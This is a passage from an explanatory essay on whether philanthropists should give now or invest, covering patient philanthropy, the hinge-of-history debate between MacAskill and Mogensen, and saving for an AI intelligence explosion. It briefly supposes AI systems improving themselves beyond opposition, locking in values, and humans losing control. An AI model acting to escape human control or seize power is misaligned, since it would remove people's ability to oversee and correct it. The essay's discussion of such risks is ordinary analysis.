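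Even a small yearly risk of losing the fund compounds over 200 years. Hoeijmakers put this risk for a well-run fund between about 0.1% a year, the risk of existential catastrophe, and roughly 4%, the share of American nonprofits that close each year. At 4%, the fund's expected size after 200 years is about five times the original gift, compared with 17,000 times without that risk. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, the fund's expected share of it falls by nine-tenths. Hoeijmakers also allowed for value drift of about 2% a year, even with a committed donor and careful legal design.

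Uncertainty about the risk helps the patient donor too. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 4%, the fund has a 41% chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk is known to be 2.05%, the average of the two, the chance is 1.6%. Most of the expected value comes from the possibility that the fund is very safe.

However, a fund may become less safe as it grows. Robert Wiblin, who led the interview, suggested that a huge endowment would attract people who want to seize it. Trammell replied that a richer fund could also pay for better protection, and Wiblin suggested splitting it up. Bouchard (2025), in the discussion below *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, estimated a chance of about 100% that governments would outlaw such funds if they grew as their supporters predict. That number is a guess, but the worry is serious, because the compounding argument gets most of its value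 from scenarios in which the fund becomes enormous and a democracy has most reason to take the money. Bouchard also repeats a claim by the philosopher David Thorstad that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. Founders Pledge's British trust is evidence that it is possible in some form, at least while the sums are small.

### Whether the poor would be better off with the money now

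Bouchard's main objection is that poor people could do the investing themselves. A donor with $10 billion could put it in an index fund returning 7% a year and give away $8.68 trillion after a century. If she gave the $10 billion to poor people now and they bought the same fund, they or their heirs would end up with the same amount. They could also spend it earlier. If they chose to spend it on food or medicine, Bouchard argues, that is probably because it helps them more.

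Trammell answered that people discount their own futures and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who cares equally about every generation should therefore be more patient on people's behalf than they would be themselves. Bouchard regards such arguments as paternalistic. The objection is somewhat persuasive when the donor overrides a person's choices about her own life, but less so when the people who lose out are great-grandchildren with no say in what she spends.

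The fact that poor people would spend the money now supports Trammell's argument for waiting only to the extent that they would do so out of impatience or because they care less about their descendants than about themselves. A mother who cared as much about her great-grandchildren as about herself might still buy food today if she expected them to be much richer.

Bouchard also argues that aid will buy less in a richer world. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. Suppose that in a hundred years the poorest countries are as rich as the United States is now, and saving a life costs $7.5 million. The $10 billion, having grown to $8.68 trillion, would then save under 1.2 million lives. With a 5% return, it would save only about 175,000.

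For this to happen, the cost of saving a life must rise by about 7.5% a year for a century. According to Hoeijmakers, GiveWell's estimate of that cost for bednets was $2,300 in both 2012 and 2019. If even one large region stayed poor, the donor could help people there much more cheaply. Trammell also pointed out that his argument requires only that some future date be better than today, even if giving now beats giving in a century. But a donor who relies on this reply has to recognise the right date when it comes, and give up the enormous multiples from waiting for centuries.

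These estimates all concern helping the poor. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no comparable model or finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. A donor who cares most about that risk can't tell from investment returns alone whether to wait, because the cheapest chance to reduce it may come this century or much later.

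## Whether the present is an unusually good time to give

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) that we "live during the hinge of history". In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he said that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical time in the history of the universe, because people could either start a galaxy-wide civilisation or end the only chance of one. If he was right, a donor who saves for two centuries may miss the best opportunity to give.

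Parfit barely argued for the claim. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill describes two views that could support it. Both assume longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most, or at least very much, when we decide what to do.

The "time of perils" view takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity became able to destroy itself when it built nuclear weapons and will soon be able to do so with engineered pathogens too, but within a few centuries it will either learn to control these technologies or spread to other planets. The view supports giving now only if the danger is temporary and people can reduce it. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and if the risk will be higher later, the later period may matter more.

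On the "value lock-in" view, people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it keep their values in force indefinitely. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writers most closely associated with this view, expect it to be smarter-than-human AI. Such a system might improve itself until nobody could oppose it. Its goals, or those of the people controlling it, would then determine what happens to the rest of the accessible universe.

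MacAskill connects the claim to giving through influentialness, his term for how much expected good a unit of resources can do when spent directly at a given time rather than invested. Leaving aside diminishing returns and the risk of losing the fund, a donor who could invest at 5% for 200 years should give now only if money is more than 17,000 times as influential today as it will be then.

Influentialness depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future but didn't know it was not influential in this sense. If a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for her money, and a future person would have an 80% chance, the money would do a third more good on average if the future person spent it.

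### MacAskill's case against the hinge claim

MacAskill takes the hinge of history claim to be that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests that "among the most influential" could mean in the top million.

MacAskill argues that before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of the whole population, as you would when estimating your chance of being one of the thousand strongest people in Britain. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, there may be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

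To raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, a person needs evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimates that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives evidence only about three times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. He describes the arguments for both views as informal ones that don't rest on data or well-understood mechanisms and generally don't extrapolate from trends.

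People do sometimes get evidence strong enough to justify believing something very improbable. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack sees a sequence that had a chance of one in 10⁶⁸, and she is right to believe what she sees. But if the cards come out in perfect order, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill is suspicious of the hinge claim for a similar reason. He thinks it more likely seems true because people are bad at judging the importance of their own time. Present events are more vivid than future ones, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, called his own time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged his ruler to unify the country.

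MacAskill also argues from past trends. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew of no threat to humanity that she could reduce, and thought slavery natural. People today should wish she had passed her money on to them. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of donors in 1920 and 1970, since scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter, for example, only in the 1980s. If influentialness has risen mainly because knowledge has grown, and knowledge keeps growing, later donors will do more good with each unit of money. He expects the case for waiting to weaken once learning slows, because each generation that waits has less of the future left to improve.

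This fits awkwardly with his 2019 guess that opportunities for giving are getting worse. In the hinge chapter he says that even the opportunities to help one's own contemporaries are far better today than in 1920 or 1970. Part of the difference is a matter of definition, because influentialness combines opportunities and knowledge, which he scores separately in his table. In 2019 he also used smallpox eradication to show how cheap the best opportunities once were, but in the chapter he doubts that a donor at the time could have told it apart from the many aid programmes that failed. The cheapest opportunities may be running out while donors get better at finding good ones. A donor deciding whether to wait ten years needs to know which is happening faster, and MacAskill gives no estimate of that.

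MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in ways that favour Parfit's view. While humanity lives on one planet, a single catastrophe could end it. A given sum is also a larger share of civilisation's resources now than it would be after people had settled other stars. And anyone can reach almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star system takes four years. But MacAskill thinks that living on two planets would give little extra protection against a hostile superintelligence, which Ord considers the largest risk. People may also stay on Earth for thousands of years, and every generation in that time would share these advantages.

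MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument for the hinge claim. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth must be temporary. People are also more likely to invent the technologies that decide the future during a period of rapid invention. MacAskill replies that rapid growth doesn't distinguish the present from other centuries in the next few thousand years, and that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

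### How to set the prior

Toby Ord disputed MacAskill's starting probability in comments on an early version of the essay. By MacAskill's account, Ord proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point in statistics for an event whose rate is unknown. If a decisive event could happen in any century but has not happened in the first n, this prior gives it a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of happening in the next. After 3,000 centuries of human history, that is about 1 in 6,000.

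MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on which people one counts. If one counts from the start of farming, about 100 centuries ago, the same formula gives about 1 in 200. He adds that, by Ord's method, the most influential people would very likely have lived in the past. He agrees that people who live early are more likely to be influential, but thinks this conclusion should come from evidence, such as how small civilisation still is, rather than from the prior.

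Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version can be true only if humanity does survive, because it requires an astronomical number of future people. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would therefore have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

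Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of people is astronomical, which makes the prior much higher. If N is the number of present and future people, in millions, the chance of being among the top million is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. Even a modest chance that N is small raises that average greatly. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive now are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is about ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

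The mathematics is right, but it supports giving now less than it seems to. Nearly all of the increase comes from futures in which nobody is left to receive the savings. Trammell's model already includes those futures in the discount rate, so a donor shouldn't count them again.

The prior also depends on what the donor compares. She can't reliably send money a million years ahead, so MacAskill considers a claim restricted to the next 1,000 years. She could also compare centuries instead of people, since she is choosing when to give. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to raise each prior to 1 in 10, measured by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

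| Claim | Prior | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top million of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion | 10¹⁷ |
| Among the top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Among the top million of 100 billion people over the next 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Among the top million, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | At least 1 in 77,000 | At most 8,600 |
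| In the most influential of the next ten centuries | 1 in 10 | None |

The hinge claim alone doesn't justify giving now, even though the last row makes it look easy to accept. Money that earns 5% a year grows 132-fold in a century, so this century must be far more influential than the next for giving now to be better. Value lock-in could create a gap that large. Once somebody has permanently fixed the world's values, a donor who wanted different ones can't change them, however much their investments have grown.

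Mogensen also criticises the argument from past trends. If influentialness has kept rising, people alive today are the most influential so far. That should seem very unlikely by MacAskill's own way of setting priors, since at least 100 billion people have already lived. MacAskill also mostly compares past periods with the present, and does little to show that a donor in 1600 could do more good than one in 1200.

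The line between spending and investing is also unclear. MacAskill counts using one's time to create more impartial altruists as investment. Yet he suggests that people in 1600 may have been influential through shaping lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. A longtermist can't define investment as spending whose benefits come later, because that describes nearly all the spending she favours. So it is unclear whether movement growth counts as spending or investment, although in 2019 MacAskill ranked it among the four most important considerations.

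Mogensen's last criticism is that a donor has to compare the good done by spending with the good done by investing at the same date. If the two have always been equal, a rising trend in what spending achieves is no reason to save. But if money will do more good next year, and it arrives safely, investing it must do more good than spending it today. The two can be equal only if enough of the money is lost or misused along the way. So the argument from past trends also requires that savings reliably reach better-informed people with good aims, and the record of long-lived funds gives little support for that.

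### Saving for an intelligence explosion

By 2026 MacAskill was discussing a wait of years rather than centuries. He now works at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for rapid change caused by AI. One such change would be an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress caused by AI systems that speed up research, including AI research. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that large donors who expect an intelligence explosion should invest now and spend most of their money while it is happening. The research they discuss in the episode is still at an early stage.

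MacAskill and Davidson think the market has not priced in the effects of advanced AI, so a donor who invests accordingly could plausibly multiply her money 10 to 100 times. She would then spend it on AI labour during the intelligence explosion. Today, a foundation that wants to do ten times as much is limited by how many good staff it and the organisations it funds can find. AI that can fully replace human workers would remove that limit. The donor could direct AI researchers to work on biodefence, information security, the inner workings of AI systems, or neglected subjects such as population ethics. MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions.

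They make an exception for early spending that lets a donor give more, and more effectively, once the explosion begins. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A small donor can give everything to existing organisations today without overwhelming them, so she gains less from AI labour. Small funders gain most from patience in Trammell's model, but that model leaves out hiring limits.

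MacAskill himself worries that the plan will fail if people can learn to give well on a large scale only by trying things in the real world and waiting for results, because more AI labour wouldn't shorten that wait. He and Davidson also discuss the risks that new donors will take the best opportunities, that a large influx of money will attract grifters, and that donors' values will drift while they save. One remedy for drift is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill returned to this idea with Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), where they discuss why wealthy donors should consider letting others do much of their giving.

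### The replies

Carol N (2026) wrote *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* for Manifund, a platform that distributes donations. According to the post, MacAskill estimates in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund puts the figure at 30–50%. Manifund has an interest in the answer, and the post half-jokingly proposes giving $100 million to Manifund's own grant programme.

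Carol N's main objection is that future donors who take AI seriously already have their wealth in AI companies. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If she waits until her investment has grown tenfold, she has $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that other donors were waiting to give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. Because everyone gets the same return, it makes no difference to her share, which falls from 50% to 1%. If her impact is proportional to her share, waiting makes sense only if conditions during the explosion make the same share of funding at least 50 times as valuable.

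MacAskill made the same argument in 2019, advising donors to give now if the pool of value-aligned money was about to grow. He expects it to grow soon. According to nescio13's *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026), he told the *Sunday Times* in November that the stock-market listing of the AI company Anthropic would bring "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the following year. The objection is strongest for causes that those new donors will support. If they fund AI safety and ignore population ethics, a donor who cares about population ethics can still expect to find it underfunded later.

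Carol N also argues that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and earn trust, and that donors learn by giving and then checking what worked. This argument is close to MacAskill's worry about real-world learning, and it implies that much ordinary giving is also preparation for later giving. In the comments on the post, Denkenberger adds that some projects can't be rushed, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter and building pilot factories. Carol N also objects to waiting until AI is powerful enough to run a foundation, because humans may have lost control by then.

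Denkenberger also quotes a harsher reply from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible to make it go well. He argues that later, people will be dead, will have lost, or will be winning with plenty of money and few decisions left to influence. He adds that investing in AI may speed up the danger. But he too sees a risk in rapid giving. In his *Monthly Roundup #45* (2026), he approves of Coefficient Giving's jump to $1 billion but warns that such a large increase could create bad incentives.

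Mowshowitz's list leaves out a future in which people survive the transition with important questions still undecided. Carol N explains that he and MacAskill differ here. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary so much in value that aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. He told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. A donor who wants to answer that question has a reason to wait for AIs that can help research it, but one who mainly wants to prevent extinction has much less reason to wait, because she needs to act before the danger arrives.

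### The evidence since 2022

Some of MacAskill's recent work favours earlier spending. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They expect very rapid progress even if developers stop increasing computing power and algorithms improve more slowly. They argue that people can't always leave the resulting challenges, including new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy, to future AI systems. Some of these challenges arise early, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe others as windows of opportunity that close early. A donor who has saved 95% of her budget for the intelligence explosion may be too late to help with either kind.

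In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks were mostly in software, and their length was measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, it was about an hour in March 2025. In a November 2026 post for Forethought about a later METR report, Davidson argued that recent evidence for shorter timelines also makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

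So MacAskill's 2022 description of the evidence as merely informal is out of date for one part of the hinge claim, how soon very powerful AI might arrive. The trend also weakens his reply to the argument from growth, because a burst of progress in the next decade would set the present apart from the centuries after it. But donors still have mainly informal arguments about whether anyone could lock in their values permanently and how much an extra million dollars would change the outcome, because the trend does not measure either.

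In 2022 MacAskill concluded that the most influential people are probably yet to be born. His 2026 proposal is hard to reconcile with that conclusion for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years, because the donors who would spend their money during it are already alive. He still advises large donors to invest, but they would now have to be ready to spend within years.
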